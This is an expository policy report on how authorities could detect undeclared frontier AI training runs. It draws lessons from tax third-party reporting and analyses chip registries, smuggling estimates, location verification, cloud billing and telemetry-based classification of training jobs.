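Before the 2008 filing deadline, SKAT also randomly assigned employees to receive a letter saying they would certainly be audited, a letter saying they had a 50% chance of being audited, or no letter. The letters raised the share of people who adjusted their returns from 13.4% to 15.0%, and nearly all the extra adjustments increased the tax due. The certain-audit letter had about twice the effect of the 50% letter. Because the letters changed the chance of an audit but not the penalties, they are good evidence that people respond to p itself.

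### Reporting and withholding in the United States

US figures show the same pattern in a larger, messier tax system. The *tax gap* is the difference between the taxes people owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time. The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), projected a gap of $696 billion for 2022, according to *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* by Barry Johnson, who was the agency's chief data officer when it published the projection. According to *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022* by the budget think tank CRFB, individuals who understated their income accounted for $381 billion of the gap, and 47% of that amount came from income with little or no third-party reporting.

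The IRS also distinguishes between income that third parties only report and income on which they withhold tax, as employers do with wages. Kleven and colleagues made the same distinction in Denmark.

| Type of income | Share hidden, Denmark | Share misreported, US |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by a third party, tax withheld | 0.2% | 1% |
| Reported by a third party, no tax withheld | 2.1% | 6% |
| Little or no third-party reporting | 15.8% (positive items only) | 55% |

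The two countries' figures are not directly comparable, because the Danish ones include only what auditors found, while the US estimates add an allowance for what auditors missed. Still, in both countries most of the improvement comes with reporting, and withholding adds a smaller one. The nearest equivalent to withholding for AI would be a cloud provider that refuses access to its chips until the developer has declared the run, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board has outlined.

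The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) explains that the US figures apply compliance rates from older audits, mainly of 2014–2016 returns, to the incomes people reported for 2022. The figures therefore cannot show whether people have become more or less honest since those audits. The IRS had planned an update for autumn 2025 but still had not published it by mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*.

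### How firms in Ecuador offset the reports

*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found that third-party reports worked much less well for company profits in Ecuador. A company there pays tax on its revenue minus its costs. When it claims its purchases as costs on its value-added tax return, it must list how much it bought from each supplier, along with the supplier's tax number. The tax authority, SRI, can add up what other companies reported buying from a firm to find the minimum that the firm must have sold. Records from customs, banks and credit card companies add to the total.

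SRI had collected this data in digital form since 2007 but seldom used it before 2011. In 24% of company tax returns, the revenue was lower than the amount third parties had reported. In 2011 and 2012 SRI emailed almost 8,000 firms about such discrepancies and asked them to file corrected returns. More than half of the discrepancies exceeded $50,000.

Only 11% to 19% of the firms filed a correction, depending on the year of the return. Some emails never arrived, but a more important reason was probably that firms did not expect any consequences. Ecuadorian law allowed prosecution for ignoring a notice only if an official had delivered it in person, and SRI had used email because it could not afford in-person delivery.

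When SRI told firms how much revenue third parties had reported, those that raised their own reported revenue did so by 93 cents for each dollar of discrepancy, and many matched the third-party figure exactly. But they also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for each dollar of added revenue, so their taxable profit rose by less than 4 cents per dollar of discrepancy.

If all the firms in the last two rounds of notices had accepted SRI's revenue figures and changed nothing else, they would have owed another $193 million in tax. The notices actually brought in about $2 million.

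Honest mistakes cannot explain much of the pattern. Before the notices, 28% of the firms had reported no revenue. When firms added costs, they preferred items that are hard to check, most often "Other Administrative Costs". Some of the added costs may still have been genuine. Companies in Ecuador sometimes understate both revenue and costs, apparently because a smaller company with a plausible profit rate attracts less attention. Third parties reported only part of each firm's costs, so SRI could not tell real costs from invented ones without the expense of a full audit, which it had hoped to avoid.

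In the first round of notices, SRI told firms only that it had found a discrepancy, without saying how large. They raised their reported revenue by 36 cents for each dollar of discrepancy, and so misreported a second time. An authority for AI could likewise ask developers to declare how much computing they had used before showing them what suppliers had reported. Declaring too little would then be evidence of deliberate concealment. Denmark does the opposite by filling in the tax return first. That prevents mistakes and reminds people of what SKAT knows, but it also lets them see which income is missing from its records.

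Value-added tax also encourages firms to report their purchases, because doing so lowers their own tax bills, and those reports expose the sellers' revenue. *No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) examined this in randomised experiments with Chilean firms. Warning firms of closer monitoring had less effect on transactions that already left a paper trail, which suggests that the trail itself was deterring evasion. But the final sale lacks a buyer's report, because a shopper has no tax to reduce and so no reason to report the purchase. A developer that rents computing likewise has no such reason to report it, unless the law requires it to.

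The problem of offsetting costs also occurs in richer countries. Joel Slemrod and colleagues studied small businesses in the United States after card companies had to report the businesses' takings, and Carrillo and colleagues describe the results as consistent with their own findings in Ecuador.

Third-party reporting may limit tax evasion even when follow-up is weak. CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds* reports that the IRS lost almost 10,000 audit and collection workers between fiscal 2024 and January 2026, and that its revenue from audits fell by 35% in fiscal 2025. Total federal tax revenue rose by 4.2% that year. This is consistent with reporting and withholding accounting for most tax compliance, although a growing economy could have produced the same result.

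### Why large employers rarely help their workers cheat

An employer and a worker could agree to report a lower wage and share the tax they save. If many did so, matching would fail, because the two false figures would agree. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2016) models why this seldom happens in large firms.

A company with many employees and complicated production needs accurate records, and many people inside it use them. A firm that wanted to cheat could give the tax authority a false set of books, but it would still need the real ones to run the business, and anyone who uses those can expose the fraud by giving them to the government. In the model, the threat of a whistleblower makes a large enough firm report honestly even if audits are rare and penalties are low.

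A simple calculation, not taken from the model, shows why size matters so much. Suppose each employee who knows about the fraud has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that somebody reports it is 1% with 10 such employees and 63% with 1,000.

The Danish data fit this explanation. Kleven and colleagues found that people who worked in firms with fewer than 10 employees were more likely to have misreported their income, even after controlling for other characteristics. They expect collusion to survive in small firms and in firms that pay off the books.

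The mechanism depends on how many people know about the fraud, so a large company can defeat it by keeping the fraud within a small group. Chip sales and cloud rentals are hard to hide this way because sales, accounting and technical staff all need to know what the company delivered. The customer's real identity is easier to conceal. A cloud provider's technicians may run 30,000 chips for a shell company without knowing that a developer is behind it, in which case they have nothing to report.

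In the model, third-party reporting improves enforcement if the government also refuses to accept losses that only the taxpayer reports, or audits them more strictly. Otherwise taxpayers can admit to the reported income and cancel it with invented losses. This condition is relevant to Ecuador, and Carrillo and colleagues similarly suggest that governments may do better to allow only deductions that are easy to verify.

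### Which conditions hold for AI developers

Supplier reports would meet some of the conditions that make third-party reporting of wages work in Denmark, and would meet more of them when a developer rents its chips than when it owns them.

| Condition | Danish wages | Rented chips | Developer's own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider has records | Yes | Yes | Of the purchase only |
| The records show the regulated amount | Yes | Partly | No |
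| The reporter gains little by lying | Usually | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| The authority can follow up discrepancies | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| Discovery takes away the gain | Yes | Only during the run | Only during the run |

A wage report gives the amount that the government taxes. A cloud bill gives only an upper limit on training compute, and a chip sales record shows even less. Like the firms in Ecuador, a developer could therefore admit to having every chip and then claim that the chips were serving customers rather than training a model.

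A large developer could hide a training run by slightly overstating the share of its computing that serves its products. OpenAI, which uses about half of its computing this way, could hide the 32,500-chip example run by declaring 52% instead of 50%.

An authority could take the approach from the tax models and treat all reported computing as training unless the developer proves otherwise. But someone would then have to check the proof, perhaps against records of customers' use, most of which the developer holds. Matching alone would work better against a company that declares no large-scale computing, since even one big cloud contract would contradict that declaration.

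Fines are rare in Denmark, yet hardly anyone there deletes wages from a tax return. When detection is nearly certain, taxpayers expect to pay the missing tax anyway, so they gain nothing by evading it, even without a fine. A developer caught after an undisclosed training run keeps most of the benefit, so even near-certain detection deters it only if the penalty exceeds the gain. Legislators who want compliance as high as the tax system's therefore need harsher penalties than the tax system uses.

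An ordinary employee can offer a large employer little in return for a false wage report, but an AI developer may be a cloud provider's biggest customer. In the earlier example, the developer gains $400 million from a hidden run and pays $198 million in rent. It could offer the provider another $50 million to stay silent and still make a large profit. The provider would also risk losing the rent if it reported honestly. The whistleblower model gives some reason to trust Amazon or Microsoft despite this, but much less reason to trust a small reseller with a dozen staff.

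Having few suppliers and few developers to watch makes an AI authority's work easier. SRI had to write to thousands of firms, whereas an authority watching 30 developers could send an investigator to each one that showed a discrepancy. It could also examine every large supplier's books, which no tax agency can do for every employer. But one false report matters far more, because a dishonest cloud provider could conceal a frontier training run, while a dishonest employer conceals only its own staff's wages, a tiny part of the national total.

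The small number of developers also makes it hard to learn whether supplier reporting works. Denmark could measure evasion because it had tens of thousands of people to audit at random. If an authority thoroughly audited 30 randomly chosen developers and found no hidden runs, the true share of developers hiding one could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. Regulators would therefore have to judge supplier reporting mostly by reasoning from cases like Denmark's.

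A developer that trains on its own chips, as Google does, resembles a self-employed person more than an employee. A law could require Google's cloud division to report on Google DeepMind, but both answer to the same executives. Google would still find it harder to hide a training run than a bicycle repairer who works alone would find it to hide income, because thousands of Google employees share the company's records and any of them who knew of an undeclared run could expose it. Outside Google, Broadcom and TSMC know how many chips they delivered, and an authority could check Google's own account against that number.

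## What records of chip sales can reveal

The check on Google's chips compares Google's own account with Broadcom's and TSMC's deliveries. An authority could run a similar check for the whole world by adding up the AI chips that factories have made and subtracting every chip whose owner it knows. The rest could be training a model in secret. The authority would need nothing from the developer hiding a run, but its count would have to be very accurate, because a large run uses only a tiny share of the world's chips.

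### The chip balance

The calculation is a simple balance:

unexplained remainder = chips made − chips with known owners − chips scrapped

The *unexplained remainder* is the number of working chips that factories have made but that no record places with an owner.

Designers and foundries can supply the first figure, and an authority could check it against the parts that went into the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks three of these: wafers from TSMC's advanced production lines, the packaging that joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory. The check is only approximate, because some chips on every wafer are defective. If 80% of them work but the designer reports that only 78% do, it can hide 2.5% of its working chips.

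Sellers and buyers supply the second figure, and owners and recyclers supply the third. Scrapping is probably the easiest entry to fake, since destroyed chips and hidden chips both disappear. A company with a million chips could falsely report 3% of them as worn out and have almost enough for the 10^26 FLOP example run.

A chip registry would keep the balance current by giving each chip an entry under its serial number. At every step, the authority would want a second record from someone else:

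| Event | Who reports it | Record to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Chip designer | Deliveries by the foundry and memory makers |
| First sale | Designer or server maker | Buyer's report |
| Export | Exporter | Customs entries in both countries |
| Resale or transfer | Old owner | New owner's report |
| Scrapping | Owner | Recycler's certificate listing serial numbers |

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the think tank CNAS, proposes part of such a registry. Companies would have to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, whenever they export or re-export a controlled AI chip or transfer its ownership. Grunewald and Fist believe BIS could introduce this requirement under its existing powers.

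The proposal aims to track chips that leave the United States, so it would miss most of the chips a domestic regulator cares about. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs data that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. A registry for finding hidden training runs would also have to cover domestic sales.

Chip companies do not already keep such a registry. Grunewald and Fist say that US chip firms often do not know where their chips end up, and that the law gives them little reason to find out. Exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, and BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties on companies that did not know about a violation.

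### A balance from public figures

In May 2026, You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, put the world's stock of AI chips at around 20 million H100-equivalents. That is also roughly the total that chip designers sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. Public estimates of who owned them at that date allow a rough balance:

| Entry | Million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Chips sold | 20 |
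| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (71%) | −14.2 |
| Chinese companies, legal purchases (about 5%) | −1.0 |
| xAI | −0.7 |
| Scrapped | Unknown |
| Left over | 4.1 |

The 71% comes from Epoch AI and the Chinese share from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of the remaining 4.1 million are not hidden. Many belong to CoreWeave and other cloud companies, which could list them in a registry. But the 4.1 million would be enough for more than 100 runs like the example, and this balance cannot show whether any of them are being used secretly.

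The subtraction is also less exact than it looks. Chip companies do not consistently publish their sales, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* combines company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Most of its ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate, and it does not account for scrapped chips. For the TPUs Google owns, the range is 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, and the gap between those figures is 43 times what the example run needs. Epoch AI is least confident about the chips Amazon designs for itself.

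Researchers outside the industry therefore cannot find a hidden run this way. Chip designers know how many chips they have shipped, so requiring them to report sales would remove most of the uncertainty about that number. The remaining errors would come mainly from false or missing reports about what happened to the chips afterwards.

### The largest run that could stay hidden

If a registry accounted for 98% of the world's chips and the total stock were 10 million H100-equivalents, the missing 2% would be 200,000, about six times what the example run needs. At the current estimate of 20 million, the missing 2% would be 400,000, about 12 times what the run needs.

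The next table shows the largest run that a developer could hide if it controlled the whole remainder. The first estimate assumes 90 days of training in 16-bit arithmetic and the second assumes nine months in 8-bit arithmetic, both at 40% utilisation.

| Share of 20 million missing | Missing H100-equivalents | 90 days, 16-bit (FLOP) | Nine months, 8-bit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000,000 | 6.2 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^28 |
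| 2% | 400,000 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 7.4 × 10^27 |
| 0.5% | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^27 |
| 0.16% | 32,500 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 6.0 × 10^26 |
| 0.03% | 5,400 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^26 |

If an authority could not account for 2% of the world's chips, it could rule out only hidden training runs above about 7 × 10^27 FLOP. That is several times the outside estimate for Anthropic's Mythos, so a developer could train a leading model of 2026 entirely on the missing chips. To rule out a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP, the authority would have to account for all but 0.03% of the world's chips.

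These are worst cases because they assume that one developer has all the missing chips and can make them work together. Thousands of small missing lots, or broken chips that nobody reported, are much less worrying than a single missing shipment of the same total size. An authority would learn more by looking for large gaps at individual companies than by looking at the world total.

Such a gap has already appeared at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. According to Bloomberg reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 are mostly newer chips, equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, or more than three times what the example run needs. Megaspeed says that it complies with export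 rules. The chips may have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI allows in its simulations for the possibility that none of them reached China.

The world's stock is also growing so fast that a registry would have to record sales almost immediately. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the stock tripled in 2025, so designers sold about 36,000 H100-equivalents a day, slightly more than the example run needs. Epoch AI finds that sales, measured in computing power, grow about 2.5-fold each year. If sales grew that fast in 2026, the stock would reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, and a 2% error would be a million H100-equivalents.

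### How many chips smugglers have moved to China

The best evidence of how many chips cannot be traced through existing records comes from smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and several groups have tried to estimate how many arrived anyway.

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Their model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each handles, using press interviews with sellers and reports of individual deals. As a separate check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s. They describe this data as patchy and probably unreliable. In 2023 they had given even odds that smugglers would move more than 12,500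 chips in 2024, less than a tenth of their later estimate.

Epoch AI tried to measure the flow of smuggled chips into China at both ends. At the export end, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations and got almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro, account for nearly 90% of that total. Epoch then subtracted for false allegations and for chips that may never have reached China, and scaled up the result to account for undiscovered smuggling, which gave an estimate of 530,000.

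For sales within China, Epoch AI adapted the CNAS method. It assumed there were between 20 and 200 sellers in 2025 and added an allowance for chips that bypass them, which gave an estimate of 700,000. The ranges of both estimates extend much further above the central figure than below it, so combining them gave a median of 660,000, slightly above the midpoint. That would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

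Epoch AI also converted the CNAS figure into H100-equivalents, along with an estimate by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk:

| Estimate | Period | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model. Epoch AI's export-side estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that about 25% of smuggling is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%. That assumption is based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Because the estimate assumes a detection rate, it is not evidence of how well anyone can detect hidden chips.

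Searching open records for individual shipments finds far less. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth $13.4 million, enough to buy about 400 H100s at the release price. In a six-month search of Chinese government records, C4ADS also found universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips. It says these counts almost certainly understate the problem.

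Customs records suggest a much larger flow. Chinese and Malaysian records of server shipments, for example, differ by $3 billion. Epoch AI also has two different estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power, just over 5% based on companies' known purchases and about 10% based on customs and production data. For a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, the difference is about a million. Smuggling could explain part of it, but the estimates also use different methods and cover different periods.

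The chips in a 3% loss may be spread among many buyers, so a secret developer may have less than 3% of the world's chips. Many of the sales that journalists uncovered were for a few hundred chips, and one of the largest, worth $120 million, was for 2,400 H100s. A buyer with only those 2,400 would need more than three years to finish the example run. A buyer with all 80,000 chips in the Supermicro case could finish it in weeks.

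The smuggling figures are also an imperfect guide to how well a domestic registry would work. Smugglers meet demand from an entire country that cannot legally buy the chips, whereas a developer in California can buy them openly and lie only about their use. Smugglers have also had no registry to evade. But chips sold within one country never pass through customs, so a domestic authority would lack the customs records that helped expose the smuggling.

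### Gaps that a registry would have to close

**Chips already sold.** A registry that begins with new sales would miss older chips. The authority would first need a census, in which owners declare what they have and chip designers supply their past sales records. Because the world's stock of chips is growing fast, the share made up of older chips shrinks quickly. A registry begun at the start of 2025 would have covered two-thirds of the stock by the end of that year. But the other third, nearly 7 million H100-equivalents, would have been enough for 200 example runs.

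**Resale and shell buyers.** The first buyer of a chip is usually a real company with a real address, so the first entry in the registry may well be accurate. The record becomes wrong when that company resells the chip without reporting it. Sellers told journalists that they used overseas shell companies and relabelled shipments as tea or toys, according to Grunewald and Fist. *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* recounts a more recent case, in which Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's latest chips in Shanghai. Their maker, Gigabyte, confirmed that it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, so its sales records were correct but out of date.

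Requiring both parties to report a resale helps only if at least one of them is honest. A stronger rule would hold the registered owner responsible for a chip until someone else accepts it in the registry. A company that had secretly sold 10,000 chips would then have to produce them or explain their absence whenever an inspector asked.

**Chips from countries that do not report.** If China stayed outside the system, the first entry in the balance would leave out the chips that Huawei designs and Chinese factories make. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. That is only 1–2% of American production, but a B300 is considerably faster than an H100, so even 62,000 of them would be more than enough for the example run. The gap matters less for finding hidden runs by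 American companies, because they would have to import Huawei's chips, and doing so openly would leave customs records.

**Companies that design their own chips.** Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's stock, and almost 4 million of them are its own TPUs. Broadcom's records offer an outside check on the number of TPUs. It shipped about 800,000 of them, or 2 million H100-equivalents, in the third quarter of 2026. If Google took over Broadcom's role, an authority would have to estimate the number of chips from TSMC's and the memory makers' records of wafers and parts. An error of 1% in that quarter's shipments would be 20,000 H100-equivalents.

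### Checking where the chips are

A registry entry may be out of date within a day of being filed, so under several proposals the chips would confirm their own location. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip, which replies with a digital signature that no other chip can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster, so a chip in Shanghai cannot pass for one next to a server in Singapore, provided that its signing key has stayed inside it.

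Grunewald and Fist suggest that owners outside the United States should have to prove periodically that their chips are not in China, as a condition of importing them. A failed check would show which chips are missing and which exporter originally sold them.

A simpler version, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, is already in use. It runs a small program on the customer's servers that collects data on the chips and combines it with signal delays to estimate their location, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The tool was optional until November 30, 2026, when Nvidia made it compulsory, but only for newer cloud companies outside the United States. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips, which is probably around 1% of the world's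 AI computing power or less.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would go further by requiring chipmakers to track their advanced chips and to tell the government if they suspect diversion (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

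The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could meet them. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which relays Foster's account, says Nvidia did not comment on it. The bill would also accept site inspections or sworn statements from companies instead of signals. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, concluded in September that signals would be the cheapest of the three.

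An owner can defeat a signal check by disconnecting the chip. The authority then can't tell whether the chip is broken, in storage or in a sealed data centre, so inspectors would have to visit some of the chips that don't respond. BIS had only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia when Grunewald and Fist wrote, so it would need to choose its visits carefully.

Inspectors could save work by checking a random sample of chips. If 32,500 out of 20 million chips are missing, a random sample of 1,400 has a 90% chance of including at least one of them. But if owners had carelessly lost track of 0.16% of the chips, the inspection would find a missing chip just as often even if nobody were hiding any. Several missing chips from the same owner would be much stronger evidence of hiding than one.

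### Why ownership does not show use

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the search for undeclared computing into two tasks. The first is to make sure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large hidden collection of chips. The second is to account for what the known data centres are doing. A perfect registry with perfect location checks would complete the first task but help little with the second, because a developer could still use registered chips for an undisclosed run.

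An authority would need access to the machines, or to people who work with them, to see what chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside chips that log their activity, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use. They expect that developers could get around all of these until researchers solve several technical problems. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could begin sooner, though a small and loyal team might evade both.

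The registered owner of a chip is often not its user, because many developers rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 9 million were available to rent. For these chips, the registry would list a cloud company as the owner, and only that company's records could show who was renting them.

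## What cloud providers can see and report

A cloud provider has to know whom to bill and for how much hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what else providers know, using the privacy policies of large and small firms and six interviews with commercial providers.

| Type of record | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
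|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Company name, bank and tax details, places from which users log in | Yes | Much of it |
| Order | Number and model of chips, data-centre site, network layout | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Billing | Hours of use, data sent in and out | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster readings | Power use, traffic between machines | Usually | Only by making the job less efficient |
| Chip readings | How busy each chip's processor and memory are | Sometimes | Only by making the job less efficient |
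| Contents of the job | Code, training data, settings | No | – |

A customer can lie about its name much more easily than about how many chips it is using. CSET's *Comment on Advanced Computing Chips Rule* argues that export controls that rely on cloud providers work only as well as the providers' identity checks, because customers may hide who or where they are.

Providers have deliberately made it hard for themselves to see the contents of a job. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers encrypt their data and keep the only keys. All three also offer "confidential computing", which processes data inside a sealed part of the hardware that the provider's staff cannot read. A provider therefore cannot tell what a model can do or what data it was trained on. The provider may not even know whether two jobs a month apart are stages in training the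 same model.

### Estimating compute from a bill

Heim and colleagues call the estimation of a customer's total computing "compute accounting". The simplest version needs only the bill. Suppose a customer has paid $67.7 million for H100s at the one-year price of $2.35 per chip-hour. It has bought 28.8 million chip-hours, which could be 20,000 chips for 60 days. At peak speed an H100 performs about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour in 16-bit arithmetic and twice as many in 8-bit. The provider does not know which the customer used or how busy it kept the chips, so the same bill fits a wide range of totals:

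| Assumption | Total compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 8-bit, chips at peak speed throughout | 2.1 × 10^26 |
| 16-bit, chips at peak speed throughout | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 8-bit, 40% utilisation | 8.2 × 10^25 |
| 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 4.1 × 10^25 |

Only the first row is a true upper bound. If the reporting threshold were 10^26 FLOP, the provider could not use the bill to show that this customer stayed below it, although the customer probably did.

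The bound is more useful for clearing smaller customers. Even at peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, 10^26 FLOP takes 14 million H100-hours, which cost about $33 million. A provider can therefore tell from the bill alone that a customer who spent less did not do an above-threshold run on its H100s. The customer could still have rented more chips elsewhere, which the next section discusses.

Besides the final training run, a bill also covers the computing that developers do to try out designs, repeat failed attempts and test the results. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, say that a developer's total use could be two to four times the compute of the final run. If the customer above performed 8.2 × 10^25 operations, its largest run may have taken only 2 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^25.

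A cloud provider can estimate a customer's computation more precisely by measuring how heavily the chips are used. Chips have built-in counters that record how many instructions they execute, and a provider that can read these counters does not have to guess the utilisation. A provider that cannot read them can estimate utilisation from power use or from the traffic between machines, but less accurately, because power use does not rise in proportion to the work done. Even an exact count of operations gives only an upper bound on the size of any one run, since the customer may have divided the operations among several jobs.

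Another weakness of a reporting rule based only on total operations is that the provider learns the total only as the customer uses the chips. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the hardware's speed too. A provider knows on the first day that a customer has reserved 32,500 connected H100s and could reach 10^26 FLOP within 90 days.

A speed threshold must be low enough to cover the clusters used for large training runs. The revoked US executive order on reporting large clusters set its threshold at 10^20 operations per second, the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic or 50,000 in 8-bit. The cluster for the example run would have been below that threshold.

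### Telling training from serving a model

A customer with 32,500 chips might be training one large model, training dozens of small ones or answering users' questions. The bill would be the same in each case, so a provider has to look at how the chips behave to tell which it is.

Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to have a recognisable pattern. Tens of thousands of chips run at a fairly constant rate and exchange data with one another in regular bursts, but little data enters or leaves the cluster. When a developer serves a model to users, the load instead rises and falls with demand, and questions and answers pass in and out all day.

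Under one proposed procedure, a provider first lists the few hardware set-ups it offers that could train a frontier model. It runs or simulates known jobs on them to learn what each kind of job looks like in its readings. It then asks every customer on that hardware to declare what the chips are for, compares the declaration with the readings, and investigates when the two disagree or the readings are unclear.

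In 2024, there was little evidence that this would work. Researchers had trained a classifier on readings from more than 3,000 jobs in an MIT dataset, and it sorted AI jobs among ten types of model with 95% accuracy. But they had run most of the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues also warned that a 5% error rate may be too high when an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

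A more direct test came in June 2026. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, asked whether readings that every recent Nvidia chip already produces are enough to recognise training. Once a second they recorded nine of them, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. None reveals a customer's code or data, and collecting them does not measurably slow the job. They made 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to the B200:

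- 867 runs trained a model, and in 421 of these the researchers tried to disguise the training.
- 352 runs used a finished model to produce text, images or other output.
- 185 runs did something else, such as physics simulations, video rendering or cryptocurrency mining.

They then trained a classifier on some of the runs and tested it on others. It classified 98.2% of them correctly, recognising 98.9% of the training jobs and wrongly flagging 3.1% of everything else. When they left one chip model out of the training data and tested the classifier on that chip, it still classified more than 99% of undisguised jobs correctly, which matters because providers keep installing new chips.

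The difference should last because training involves extra computation that a developer can rearrange but cannot leave out. To learn from a piece of text, a model first processes it and then works backwards to adjust its weights. The second step takes about twice as much computation as the first, so training on a text takes roughly three times as much computation as processing it alone. Rahman and Tajdari also cite a study of Microsoft's data centres that found different patterns of power use in training and serving, which suggests that the difference persists at a much larger scale.

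The classifier was tested on at most eight chips at a time, whereas a frontier training run uses tens of thousands. Larger runs may be easier to recognise because their chips have to exchange more data, and in the test, jobs on several chips were easier to detect. Deliberate disguise lowered the classifier's accuracy, especially when it had not been trained on that kind of disguise.

Even with a 3% false-alarm rate, most alarms will be false if hidden runs are rare enough. If a provider has 1,000 large jobs that are not training and ten undeclared training runs, at the rates in the study it would flag about 31 of the other jobs and all ten training runs, so about three in four alarms would be false. However, the rates apply to 30-second stretches of a job, and a real run provides months of readings. Averaging them should remove many of the errors, unless the classifier makes the same mistake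 throughout a particular job. Either way, an alarm is better treated as a reason to question the customer than as proof of an offence.

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving users. The model produces many answers, and the training software adjusts its weights according to how good the answers were. The chips that produce these answers do the same work as chips that serve users, so a provider may mistake part of the run for serving.

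Classification would help most with the largest customers. OpenAI's bills, for example, are always far above any threshold, so a provider couldn't use them to detect a hidden run on 32,500 chips. Traffic between machines shows which chips are working on the same job, so a provider could use it to distinguish one run on 32,500 chips from a hundred experiments on 325 chips each. If OpenAI had to declare the site and dates of every large run, an authority could check the provider's list of large training jobs for any that OpenAI hadn't declared.

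### The know-your-customer proposal

These records help an authority only if it knows who the customer really is. Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that the US government require cloud providers to identify their largest customers, much as banks identify theirs. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* recommends the same scheme to support export controls, and points out that a cloud provider, unlike a chip seller, can cut off a customer's access at any time.

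The provider would first identify the company from its proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, directors and senior managers. Next it would identify the people behind it, including everyone who owns at least a quarter of the company or has substantial control over it, and record each person's name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and official identity number. It would check these details against government registries, ask what the computing is for and, where relevant, find out who is subletting the chips.

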